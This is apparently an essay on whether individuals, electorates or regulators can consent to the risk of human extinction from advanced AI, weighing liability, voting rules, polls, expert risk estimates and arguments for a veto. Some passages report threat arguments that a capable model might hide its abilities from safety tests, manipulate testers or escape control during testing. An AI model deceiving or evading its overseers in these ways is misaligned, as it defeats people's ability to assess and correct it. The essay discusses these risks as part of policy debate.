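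Researchers disagree about how much to rely on liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduced proper regulation. Weil's best argument is that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, so it makes sense to give them a financial reason to use that knowledge. But he concedes that if near misses turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with medicines. For extinction, the near misses would have to number in the millions, so his concession seems to apply to most of these risks.

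Lawmakers have moved only part of the way towards his proposal. California's governor vetoed a bill on advanced AI in September 2024. A year later he signed a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability. But the European Union's revised directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software, including AI, and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Victims must prove that a defect caused their injury, but not that the company was careless. A company can usually escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, which is a generous defence for systems that their own makers do not fully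 understand. Developers do not have to pay for near-catastrophes under either the Californian law or the European directive.

Developers could instead pay people in advance for the risk of extinction, as the factory's owners might pay their neighbours. Everyone would then be alive to receive the money. At $10 per person, a company whose model had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people would owe $80 billion. If anyone could refuse the money and stop the release, the company would still need everyone's consent. Otherwise, somebody else would have to decide whether the risk was acceptable.

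## Voting in place of individual consent

The usual democratic answer is that the public should decide, directly or through elected representatives. Democratic authorization is the approval of a risk by a collective procedure that binds even those who voted against it. If 6,000 of the fertiliser factory's 10,000 neighbours vote for it, the other 4,000 are exposed to its emissions too.

Defenders of voting can accept that those 4,000 people didn't agree. Their argument starts from the fact that the factory opens either for everybody or for nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* summarises a version by the philosopher Peter Singer. When people insist on different ways of arranging something they share, each of them in a sense claims to be dictator over it. These claims can't all succeed, but people can compromise equally by accepting one vote each. A neighbour who vetoes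 the factory makes a similar claim, because the veto decides the matter for 9,999 others.

Majority rule also removes the advantage that unanimity gives to the existing arrangement, which a defender of consent may want to keep for people who already have clean air. The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued that people who must live under a decision they opposed are not governing themselves. He seems right, because an outvoted neighbour hasn't consented to the decision, even though she had a fair share in making it.

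Giving everyone an equal say does not require majority rule. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, describes "lottery voting", in which everyone votes and an official draws one vote at random to decide the outcome. A factory with 60 per cent support would have a 60 per cent chance of opening. Each vote is equally likely to be decisive, and a group that always loses under majority rule would sometimes win. Saunders argues that majority rule therefore needs a defence beyond political equality, but doesn't claim that lottery voting is the best procedure.

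Lottery voting works badly for projects that could cause irreversible harm. Suppose 5 per cent of voters favour a very dangerous project and the question comes up every year. One draw in their favour is enough to start it, and the chance of at least one such draw in fourteen years is about 51 per cent.

### How often a voter gets her way

Rae (1969), in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice*, defends majority rule without relying on fairness. Like Buchanan and Tullock, he asks how many members of a committee should have to agree before it can impose a policy, but he compares the rules by how often each lets a member get her way.

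A member can lose in two ways. The committee can reject a proposal she supports or adopt one she opposes. Rae assumes that members vote independently, that each is equally likely to vote for or against, and that every issue matters equally to them. Five people can then vote in 32 equally likely ways. If a proposal needs three votes, one that she supports fails in five of the 32 cases, when at most one colleague joins her. One that she opposes passes in another five, when at least three colleagues vote for it. These are the results for each possible rule:

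| Votes required | Cases where she wants a proposal and it fails | Cases where she opposes a proposal and it passes | Total out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 15 |

A committee member gets her way most often under majority rule. Taylor (1969) proved this for committees in general in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Giving every member a veto protects her completely from unwanted proposals, but it also lets her colleagues block nearly everything she wants.

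The table counts both kinds of loss equally. Rae remarks in a note that a conservative might give more weight to unwanted change, and someone whom a proposal might kill has a better reason to do so. Suppose an unwanted policy is *w* times as bad as missing a wanted one. In a group of *n* people, raising the requirement from *k* votes to *k* + 1 makes a difference only when exactly *k* people support a proposal. Those *k* people then lose something they wanted, and the other *n* − *k* escape something they opposed. A member who is equally likely to be any of them gains from the stricter rule if

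*w*(*n* − *k*) > *k*

In a large group, the best rule therefore requires a share of the votes close to *w*/(1 + *w*). That share is half if both kinds of loss are equally bad, nine-tenths if an unwanted policy is nine times as bad as missing a wanted one, and 99 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. All 10,000 neighbours would want each of them to have a veto only if an unwanted factory were more than 9,999 times as bad as missing a wanted one.

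That seems far too high for the factory, because many people accept a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for small benefits. A project with a serious chance of killing everyone could justify requiring a much larger majority. It would justify giving each of eight billion people a veto only if *w* were about eight billion, although someone who thinks no benefit could justify the risk would still want a veto.

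Rae's theorem also assumes that each voter is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal. A woman with weak lungs is more likely to oppose the next factory, and she may lose every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such persistent minorities as a problem even when the majority means well, and says that on one egalitarian view a democracy has less authority over them. The theorem is also about how often people get their way over many votes. A voter can accept losing one vote because she will probably win others, but if that vote leads to human extinction, she will have no later votes to win.

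### What share of a group is enough

Grill (2009), in *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, seeks something closer to consent than a vote. He notes that a legitimate parliament may be entitled to restrict people's options, but he thinks consent is a more substantial justification. He considers public health measures such as adding fluoride to tap water, which some people want, others refuse, and nobody can opt out of. He asks when an official may treat a divided group as if it had consented.

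The simplest rule requires a large enough fraction of the group to agree. But some people may agree to a restriction that barely affects them because they think it will be good for others who don't want it. Grill sees such votes as helping to impose the policy on the others, and he doubts that a million of them would make it any more acceptable than a thousand would.

An official could count only people who agree for their own sake, and require them to make up 70 per cent of the group. Suppose a town of 24 is considering a ban on gambling. Twenty are addicts who want the ban for themselves, two hardly ever gamble but support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and oppose it. The self-interested supporters make up 83 per cent, so the town consents. If five more altruistic supporters move in, the figure falls to 69 per cent and the town no longer consents. If four more opponents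 move in instead, it falls to 71 per cent and the town still consents. It is odd that five extra supporters can defeat the ban when four extra opponents can't. Grill therefore suggests comparing self-interested supporters with opponents and leaving altruists out, or giving them less weight.

Counting the fraction in favour also leaves out how much people stand to gain or lose. Grill imagines a Spartan barracks where 81 per cent of the warriors mildly favour a ban on loitering in the courtyard. The other 19 per cent find army life bearable only because of their afternoons there. In an Athenian barracks, 81 per cent desperately want a new courtyard, and 19 per cent object on principle but would hardly be affected. Under an 80 per cent rule, both groups count as consenting, but Grill thinks only the Athenians should.

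If the official adds up everyone's net gains and losses, whether or not they consent, then consent no longer affects the result and the rule becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Grill considers ways to avoid this, such as ignoring any benefit to people who refuse, but doesn't settle on one. He also doesn't name a fraction that is always enough, and he allows that a liberal might give up on group consent and look for another justification.

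His difficulty would be just as serious with advanced AI. Suppose a project has a 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, which costs each person $200,000 at the earlier price of $10 million per death. If 80 per cent of people expect $300,000 in benefits and the rest expect nothing, the average net gain is $40,000 per person. The cost-benefit rule therefore treats the group as consenting, although a fifth of its members would bear the risk without any benefit. A rule requiring 80 per cent of the vote would also approve the project. Rejecting it on the minority's behalf requires a limit on what the majority's gains can justify, and counting votes can't determine that limit.

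### Consent from the population at large

Häggström asks for collective consent without saying what share of the vote it would need. He imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it starts to open. Jumping the gap would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing the driver and his three passengers. The driver asks whether he should try, and any sensible passenger would say no.

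Häggström thinks that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had an even stronger duty to hold back from releasing GPT-5. Nobody could give Altman a reliable probability of disaster, and billions of lives were at stake instead of four. Unlike the driver, who had asked his passengers, Altman had asked few or none of the people he might endanger.

Häggström accepts the paralysis argument, so he does not conclude that Altman needed everyone's informed consent. He adds that individual vetoes would have stopped the technological progress that created so much wealth. Hansson would not use the term "informed consent" for anything weaker than a veto, so Häggström concludes that this medical idea is a poor fit for engineering on the scale of a society.

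He still thinks it is wrong for AI companies to go ahead without "democratically legitimate collective consent from the population at large". This is partly because of the risk of extinction. But even if the companies' plans succeed, he expects AI to disrupt every part of the labour market and transform society, and he thinks doing this to people without clear democratic consent would be unjust. Elections would provide that consent if AI risk were central to the campaigns and voters understood it. In August 2025 he wrote, "At present, we have none of this."

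Häggström can consistently reject an individual veto and still demand collective consent, because a majority's refusal is very different from one person's. But his argument about social change would also have required collective consent to railways, electricity and the internet. They too transformed work and daily life, and no country held an election to approve them. Much of the progress that he wants to protect from individual vetoes therefore lacked collective consent as well. He could reply that AI may change society faster and more thoroughly than those inventions did. The danger of extinction is a better reason to treat AI differently, since none of them seemed likely to kill everyone.

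### What the public has said

Häggström also believes that a silent majority, at least in the West, wants to slow the race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. He cites press reports on two surveys. In a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 63 per cent of Americans wanted regulation to aim to actively prevent superintelligent AI. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of more than 2,000 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, 60 per cent favoured outlawing the development of AI "smarter than humans", and 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

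The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do it safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers. The second condition would give the population something like a collective veto, because even a project that scientists considered safe would need public support. But the statement doesn't specify which public has to agree, how to measure its support, or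 whether 55 per cent would count as strong.

Sampling error in a random sample of 2,000 people is only about two percentage points, too small to explain these results. The wording is a bigger concern. The 64 per cent combines people who would accept superhuman AI once it was proven safe with people who never would. All three organisations that paid for the polls favour stricter controls, and a question that mentioned delayed cures or a Chinese lead in AI might well have got different answers. Respondents also know that nothing will happen as a result of their answers.

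The polls are therefore weak evidence of how people would vote after a long campaign, but better evidence against the claim that the public has already agreed. If a project needs approval, its supporters have to show that they have it, and 5 per cent support for the fastest course does little to show that.

### Voting on other people's lives

If a majority voted to accept a 2 per cent risk of extinction, those who voted against it might ask what right the majority had to risk their lives. One answer is that democracies have imposed a risk of death on unwilling citizens before. The United States drafted about ten million men during the Second World War, including many who did not want to serve, and some of them died.

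Conscription is a weaker precedent than it looks. Its defenders usually argue that the country already faces an enemy who threatens everyone, including the draftees, and that too few people will volunteer, whereas a company that builds a dangerous AI system is creating the threat. Many countries that conscript also excuse conscientious objectors, even in wartime. They can do that because the army can fight without them, but nobody could exempt people who object to a dangerous AI system from human extinction.

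The taxi example shows why the source of the danger matters. If two of the three passengers want to jump the bridge and the third refuses, the driver should surely wait, since waiting takes five minutes and endangers nobody. If the car is stuck on a bridge that is about to collapse, and some passengers want to drive on while others want to reverse, a vote seems much fairer, because every option puts somebody's life at risk against her will. How far a vote can authorise advanced AI therefore depends partly on whether stopping its development is closer to the first case, where waiting is safe, or the second, where staying put is dangerous.

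Democratic theorists also put limits on what a majority may decide. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that an assembly can't legitimately take away its citizens' political rights, because its authority comes from those rights. John Locke thought a citizen could not consent to give anyone certain powers, such as the power to rule her arbitrarily. If a majority may not abolish a minority's rights with certainty, it is hard to see why it may accept a large chance of the minority's death, which would end those rights too. But these limits can't rule out every risk of death, or governments could never approve a vaccine or build a road. Like rights theories, they need a way to distinguish large risks from small ones.

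### Which voters count

About 155 million people voted in the 2024 American presidential election, less than 2 per cent of the world's population. If American companies endanger the whole world, even a unanimous American vote would leave out nearly everyone at risk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar case, in which activities in one society pollute another. On one principle, everyone whom a decision coerces or imposes duties on should have a say. This would exclude the foreigners who breathe the pollution, because the decision does neither to them. On a second principle, everyone the decision affects should have a say, which would include them. The encyclopedia finds this second principle unclear and morally problematic. For instance, having a say could mean having a vote or merely being able to bargain with the polluter.

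Before people can vote on ordinary pollution, such as smoke from a factory, somebody has to decide who is affected. That is easy for a risk of extinction, which affects every living person, but collecting their votes would be much harder. No institution could hold a worldwide referendum, and billions of people live under governments that don't allow free elections. Children make up more than a quarter of the world's population, and most countries would not let them vote even if a referendum took place.

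Governments could negotiate on their people's behalf instead. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States first, because the leading companies are there, and binding international agreements soon after. A treaty ratified by most of the world's governments would have a better claim to represent the people at risk than an American law would, though ratification by unelected governments would add little to its democratic authority.

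### How much voters need to know

A patient's consent counts only if she understands her options. Zwolinski, in *Medical vs. Democratic Consent*, points out that a vote counts even if the voter doesn't know who else is running. He finds this puzzling. A patient's choice affects mainly herself, whereas political decisions affect other people and can authorise deadly force, so one might expect a higher standard for voters than for patients.

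Individual voters have little reason to meet a higher standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that one vote has a 1 in 100 million chance of deciding an American presidential election. Someone who spent a month studying AI safety before voting would almost certainly not change the result.

Large groups can sometimes judge well even if their members know little. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. With 10,000 voters, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time if each voter is right 51 per cent of the time, but only about 2 per cent of the time if each is right 49 per cent of the time. People who learn about AI from the same films and company announcements are also likely to make the same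 mistakes, so adding more of them may not help much.

Voters could leave the factual question to others. One view in the encyclopedia is that citizens should choose a society's aims, while their representatives work out how to achieve them. For AI, voters might decide how large a risk of extinction they would accept in return for its likely benefits, which is close to what Aaronson calls a Faust parameter. Specialists would then judge whether a system stayed within that limit. Suppose the highest risks that five voters would accept are 0, 0, one in a million, 1 per cent and 2 per cent. Unanimity would set the limit at zero, while majority rule would set it at one in a million, because three of the five would accept that much and only two would accept more. Majority rule would therefore prevent a few very cautious or very bold people from deciding for everyone.

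This division of labour works only if specialists can measure the risk. Häggström argues that the companies' safety tests can't measure it, because no finite set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use, and a capable model might hide what it can do. He puts the current danger in double-digit percentages, many times higher than Aaronson's estimate. If nobody can give voters a reliable figure, his condition that voters be well informed may be impossible to meet, and demanding it would amount to the kind of ban he objects to in the individual veto.

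Häggström can reasonably reply that people who join medical trials can give valid consent without knowing the odds, provided the investigators tell them how much is unknown. An electorate could consent on the same terms, though it might well refuse. He puts the burden of proof on the developers, so he would presumably accept a refusal.

### What an election authorises

Most voters never vote on one risk by itself. As Zwolinski says, they choose between candidates who each support a bundle of policies. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, which they said hindered innovation. Donald Trump won and revoked the order on his first day in office. His supporters could fairly say that voters had approved lighter regulation, but it is much harder to say that they had approved a risk of extinction, which the platform did not mention.

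Electing a government is different from approving a deadly risk, as Australia's votes on conscription show. In October 1916 the prime minister, Billy Hughes, asked voters whether the government should conscript men to fight overseas, and they narrowly refused. In May 1917 Hughes won a general election by a wide margin, after promising not to introduce conscription without asking them again. He held another vote that December, and nearly 54 per cent said no. If his election victory had counted as approval, Australia would have conscripted men to fight overseas against the wishes of most of its voters.

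Governments have taken even larger risks without asking anyone. Before the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought this very unlikely, but, as Häggström recounts, they still described further work on the question as "highly desirable" in their report. The Americans who had re-elected Franklin Roosevelt eight months earlier didn't know the project existed. If voting for a president authorised whatever his administration later did, they had approved the test without knowing about it.

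A legislature could authorise a specific risk by passing a law about it, and some have come close. California's 2025 law on AI safety plans and incident reports covers catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act, which an elected parliament had to approve, requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". One could argue that lawmakers have authorised companies to build these models by regulating them, just as speed limits imply that people may drive.

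The comparison with driving is only partly convincing. Legislators who set a speed limit know roughly how many people will still die on the roads and can judge whether that number is acceptable. Neither law sets a maximum probability of catastrophe or requires a public body to approve a model before its release. Lawmakers have approved some precautions but still largely leave the first decision about how much risk is acceptable to the companies that profit from it.

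The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is further from democratic authorization. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. According to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, it is voluntary and covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. These measures might make an accident less likely, and an elected president took part. But Congress didn't vote on the accord, and the companies remain legally free to ignore it, whereas democratic authorization has to bind even the people who lose the vote.

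## The case for a veto over catastrophic AI risk

In Häggström's taxi example, the driver must wait at the opening bridge if even one passenger refuses to cross. Nobody would complain that this gives the passenger too much power.

Adding passengers doesn't seem to change that. Suppose a ferry captain could save five minutes by crossing a reef, with a 1 per cent chance of drowning all 1,000 people on board. If each passenger agreed with probability 0.999, independently of the others, they would all agree only 37 per cent of the time. The captain would still have a poor excuse for ignoring a refusal if he said that a crowd that size usually includes somebody difficult.

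It matters whether people can leave. If the taxi driver lets the nervous passenger out before he jumps, she can no longer object on her own account, and the others may take their chances. Her refusal has to stop the car only while she is in it. But nobody can get out of the way of an AI system that escapes human control and kills everyone, so refusing protects a person only if it stops the company from building or releasing the system. This is the core of the case for a veto. The rest is an argument that weaker protections, which may be good enough for factories and traffic, fail here.

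### How likely experts think it is

If the danger were small enough, a de minimis threshold would exempt it. The danger in question is existential risk, a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts two extreme views. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives a 99 per cent chance that AI causes such a catastrophe, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Surveys of larger groups give figures in between:

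| Who answered | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2023) | The same, because people cannot control advanced AI | 10% |
| AI specialists (Forecasting Research Institute, 2022) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2022) | AI causes extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |

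AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, and varied the wording of its questions between respondents. The median estimate doubled when the question mentioned losing control of AI. This is inconsistent, because losing control is only one way in which AI could destroy humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. The inconsistency suggests that the answers are rough impressions. The median also does not show how many respondents were worried. Field reports that roughly 40 per cent gave catastrophic outcomes a chance of more than 10 per cent.

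The Forecasting Research Institute collected its figures in a tournament held before the release of ChatGPT. Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well at predicting events such as elections. Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, so it is hard to know whether superforecasters' skill extends to it.

Field's own survey measured agreement with statements rather than estimates of probability. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 replied. Seventy-seven per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The respondents who knew least about AI safety worried least. This may be because learning about AI safety makes people worry, or because people who find a danger implausible don't read about it. Most of the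 safety researchers in the sample came from an AI safety fellowship, and many of them were presumably worried before they joined.

Estimates from inside the companies are often vaguer than they sound. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave a 10 to 25 per cent chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation, which includes people's misuse of AI and outcomes other than extinction. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that a safety researcher leaving Anthropic in September 2026 gave that chance for the next ten years. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, says that unnamed engineers at leading companies have told him 60 or 70 per cent.

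According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), Russell also compared the industry with European nuclear plants, which must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said AI companies were "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". That cannot be right, because even certain extinction within a year would be only 10 million times the limit. But a 10 to 20 per cent risk spread over ten years would still be roughly 100,000 to 200,000 times the limit, which supports his argument. Sarah Erfani, who was on the same panel, did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but she too wanted people to start reducing the risks now.

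Yampolskiy's 99 per cent also expresses a belief rather than a measurement. In a September interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he explained that he based it on his belief that nobody can control a superintelligence, just as nobody can build a perpetual motion machine. His figure also assumes that somebody builds a superintelligence, whereas survey respondents could allow for the chance that nobody does.

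None of these numbers is reliable enough for an insurer to use. But exempting a risk as de minimis requires confidence that it is tiny, and the disagreement makes that confidence hard to justify. Even the superforecasters' estimate is 3,800 times one in a million. Suppose a regulator is 99 per cent sure that LeCun is right and the risk is zero, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. Her overall estimate is then 0.05 per cent, or 500 times one in a million. To bring it below one in a million, she would have to be more than 99.998 per cent sure that LeCun is right.

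The same reasoning gives some weight to any crank who predicts the end of the world, but a regulator can often be 99.998 per cent sure that a crank is wrong. It is much harder to be that sure when many of the people building AI share the worry.

These estimates cover AI development as a whole, whereas a veto would apply to one project at a time. If 1,000 releases shared a 5 per cent risk equally, each would carry a risk of about 1 in 20,000, still fifty times one in a million. A threshold could exempt many minor releases, but probably not the most capable new systems.

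### Nobody outside it and nothing after it

Reciprocity works in the example of the hundred towns because every town hosts a dangerous plant. Yampolskiy thinks only companies in the United States and China can now train the most powerful models. A nurse in Lagos cannot expose those companies to a comparable danger, so they would have to repay her in benefits. At the earlier price of $10 million per death, they would owe her $500,000 for a 5 per cent risk of death, or about 36 times the world's yearly output per person. The companies could object that this price comes from rich countries, and that AI might cure the disease most likely to kill her. But she would bear the risk now for benefits they only hope to provide.

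Agreeing to rules may give a person little protection against a risk of extinction. *Ex ante* contractualists look for the person with the strongest complaint, which helps a woman whose house receives all of a factory's emissions. But a risk of extinction falls on everyone equally, so nobody has a stronger complaint than anyone else, and if each person also expects to gain, the theory may permit the project. Voting is also a weak safeguard, because no later electorate could correct a mistake that caused extinction.

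Losing control of AI could have the same effect even if people survived. In The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025), Russell compares humanity's future position with that of gorillas, which have no say in whether they continue to exist because humans are so much more intelligent. People in that position could still hold elections, but could not use them to remove the AI from power.

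Compensation fails most clearly, because nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Yampolskiy makes this point about legal penalties when he asks, "You're going to fine them for destroying humanity?" in an interview that the blogger shanzson transcribed in *Top 10 most compelling arguments against superintelligent AI*.

Refusing a safe AI system is a much smaller mistake than accepting one that causes extinction, because people can accept the safe system a year later, while extinction is permanent. But about 60 million people die each year, and if the system would have prevented a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Reducing the chance of extinction by 0.075 percentage points would save the same number in expectation, out of the eight billion people now alive. So if releasing the system today carried a 1 per cent risk of extinction, waiting a year would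 be worthwhile as long as safety work in that year removed at least about a thirteenth of the risk.

Counting future generations would make the case for waiting much stronger. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could still live on Earth, so even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would mean an expected loss of ten billion lives. He has some sympathy with this argument but now regards it as an impractical detour, because people who might die by 2030, along with everyone they love, already have reason enough to object.

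### A veto over one kind of project

The paralysis argument depends on its second step, that almost everyone does the things the rule covers. That step would be false if the rule required everyone's consent only for projects that might kill everyone, because hardly anyone trains advanced AI. The residents could still drive and light coal fires without asking anybody.

Yampolskiy would stop companies from training general models on all available data to make them as capable as possible, but would let them build narrow tools that do one job, such as predicting how proteins fold. He thinks such tools could provide "all the economic and knowledge benefits". That seems too optimistic, since people use general models for millions of small tasks that no company would build a separate tool for. But giving up some of those uses would be a much smaller loss than giving up cars and power stations.

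The line is also harder to draw than the contrast with driving suggests. Hundreds of millions of people already use general models, and a veto over all of them would cover office software and web search. A veto over only the most dangerous models requires someone to decide which those are. If each person could decide, someone would say that phone masts or vaccines might wipe out humanity, and the stalemate would return. If officials decided, they could remove everyone's veto by declaring a system safe. Officials might instead use a rough proxy, such as the computing power used in training, but companies that found ways to build equally capable models with less computing power would then escape the veto.

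Another difficulty is that a veto over release might come too late. Häggström points out that a company has to let its staff use a model in order to test it, and that a model skilled at manipulation might manipulate the testers. Yampolskiy worries that a system could escape while engineers were still testing it. People would therefore have to be able to refuse before training, when even the developers knew little about what the system could do.

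The veto's narrowness answers the objection that society could not function under it, but is not a reason to grant the veto. A society could also function if any one person could forbid the sale of a particular brand of chewing gum. The reason for a veto has to come from the danger, or from what people owe one another when they create it.

### Permission, licences and bans

Russell often describes the wrong of imposing AI risk in terms of consent. In his interview on The Diary Of A CEO, he accuses AI companies of playing "Russian roulette with every human being" "without our permission". At the New Delhi summit in February, he told AFP that governments that allow this are guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" (Fortune, 2026).

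When the interviewer offered Russell an imaginary button that would stop all progress in AI, however, he said he would "not yet" press it, because there was still a decent chance of guaranteeing safety. He wants governments to hold up the race until companies can show that their systems are safe. In NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he calls this "a barrier across the track" and compares it with the approval of aeroplanes and medicines. Regulators approve aeroplanes without asking the people who live under the flight path, and a company that met Russell's standard could likewise go ahead over the objections of people who disbelieved the evidence.

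Yampolskiy (2013) compared AI research with medical research, noting that governments ban or restrict certain experiments on human beings because of the harm to the subjects, and suggested that some AI research belongs in the same category. In the interview that shanzson transcribed, he tells developers that there are "8 billion people you are experimenting on without permission".

Yampolskiy's other views imply that asking people for permission would do little to meet his objection. If nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, nobody can tell the world's eight billion people what they would be agreeing to. People who join medical trials can accept unknown risks, but Yampolskiy believes that the outcome of building a superintelligence is uncontrollable, so his objection would stand even if everyone on Earth agreed.

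The policies Yampolskiy supports have become stricter. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) put the burden of proof on companies and called for a pause "while we collectively consider the consequences". By September 2026, he was telling The Great Simplification that a pause was not enough and the ban had to be permanent. He also urged listeners to vote for politicians who could influence the decision. But he values the vote as a means to the ban, and nothing suggests that he would accept superintelligence if a majority wanted it.

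Häggström, by contrast, asks for collective democratic consent, which could authorise AI companies to continue. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which Russell signed, calls for a ban that could be lifted under certain conditions, including strong public support. None of these people proposes that one person's refusal should be enough to stop the companies. They agree that the companies lack permission but disagree about whether a regulator, an electorate or nobody could grant it.

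### What would make it an individual veto

The taxi case is weaker evidence for a veto than it first appears, because the jump fails an ordinary cost-benefit analysis whether or not anyone objects. It saves four people five minutes each but carries an expected 0.04 deaths, which cost $400,000 at the earlier price.

A better test would make the jump worth the risk. Suppose two of the passengers are gravely ill, and each is 20 percentage points more likely to survive if the taxi reaches the hospital in time. The third is healthy, refuses to consent to the jump, and cannot get out. Jumping would now save 0.4 lives in expectation and lose 0.04. Anyone who thinks the driver must still wait believes the healthy passenger has a veto, but for those who think the driver may jump, the original case shows only that drivers should not take foolish risks.

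People who want to build advanced AI would compare it to the trip to the hospital, since they expect it to cure diseases. Häggström grants that GPT-5 might do far more good than saving five minutes, but if the risk is anywhere near his own double-digit percentage estimate, going ahead is surely still a bad bet. That would be just as good a reason to stop even if nobody had refused.

The failure of the other remedies shows that people need stronger protection than a promise of compensation or a bare majority, but not that this protection must be a veto. Russell's licence and Yampolskiy's ban are also stronger. Wrongly allowing a dangerous system is worse than wrongly blocking a safe one, which is a reason to make it harder to go ahead, but a few vetoes would provide most of that benefit. Suppose each of several independent reviewers wrongly passes a dangerous system 5 per cent of the time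 and wrongly blocks a safe one equally often. If any of three reviewers can block a system, a dangerous one gets through once in 8,000 cases and a safe one 86 per cent of the time. With 100 reviewers, a safe one gets through less than 1 per cent of the time.

If each of eight billion people had a veto, even a safe system would never be approved. The argument for waiting treated a refusal as a delay that people could end once they knew more. But some people have a Faust parameter of zero, meaning they would accept no risk of catastrophe in exchange for AI's benefits. Their vetoes would make the delay permanent, so the loss would be far more than one year's benefits.

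A defender could base the veto on each person's claim not to be killed, but the risk of extinction would then have to be compared with other risks of death that each person faces. A 5 per cent risk spread over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, roughly four times an American's chance of dying on the road. The superforecasters' estimate comes to about 1 in 20,000 a year, less than half the risk from traffic. If they are right, a veto based on the size of the risk to each person could not cover AI without also covering American driving, and the argument from narrowness would fail. Extinction differs from other risks of death because it would kill everyone at once and prevent later generations from existing. That is a loss to humanity as a whole, and it is not obvious why any one person should be able to decide for humanity.

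The missing premise might be that humanity's survival belongs to everyone in common, and that nobody may stake what people own in common unless every owner agrees. Suppose four sisters inherit a house, and three want to bet it at favourable odds. Most people would say they need the fourth sister's agreement, even though she owns only a quarter of the house. This premise would give each person a veto over a risk of extinction but not over driving, since a driver doesn't stake anything that belongs to everyone.

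Even with houses, a co-owner's veto has limits. In many countries, owners who cannot agree may ask a court to order a sale, so the fourth sister cannot keep the others' money in the house forever. A defender of the veto can answer that the court gives her a quarter of the price to leave with, whereas if an AI company loses its bet, she has no share to take and nowhere to go.

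## The case against such a veto

When the fourth sister refuses the bet on the house, the others lose only a chance of winning money, but some people might die as a result of a refusal that stopped advanced AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and says AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a woman dying of cancer could object that nobody asked for her consent to a ban, which is much the same objection her healthy neighbour makes to the risk.

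### What waiting costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates what people now alive stand to lose by waiting to build superintelligence. He likens building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, because about 170,000 people die every day without it.

His simplest model compares average life expectancy with and without superintelligence. Without it, people have about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, launching raises life expectancy when

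(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

So any risk below about 97 per cent is worth taking. That limit assumes an enormous benefit, but the argument also works with much smaller ones. If AI added only twenty years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. A gain of just over two years would justify a 5 per cent risk, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey.

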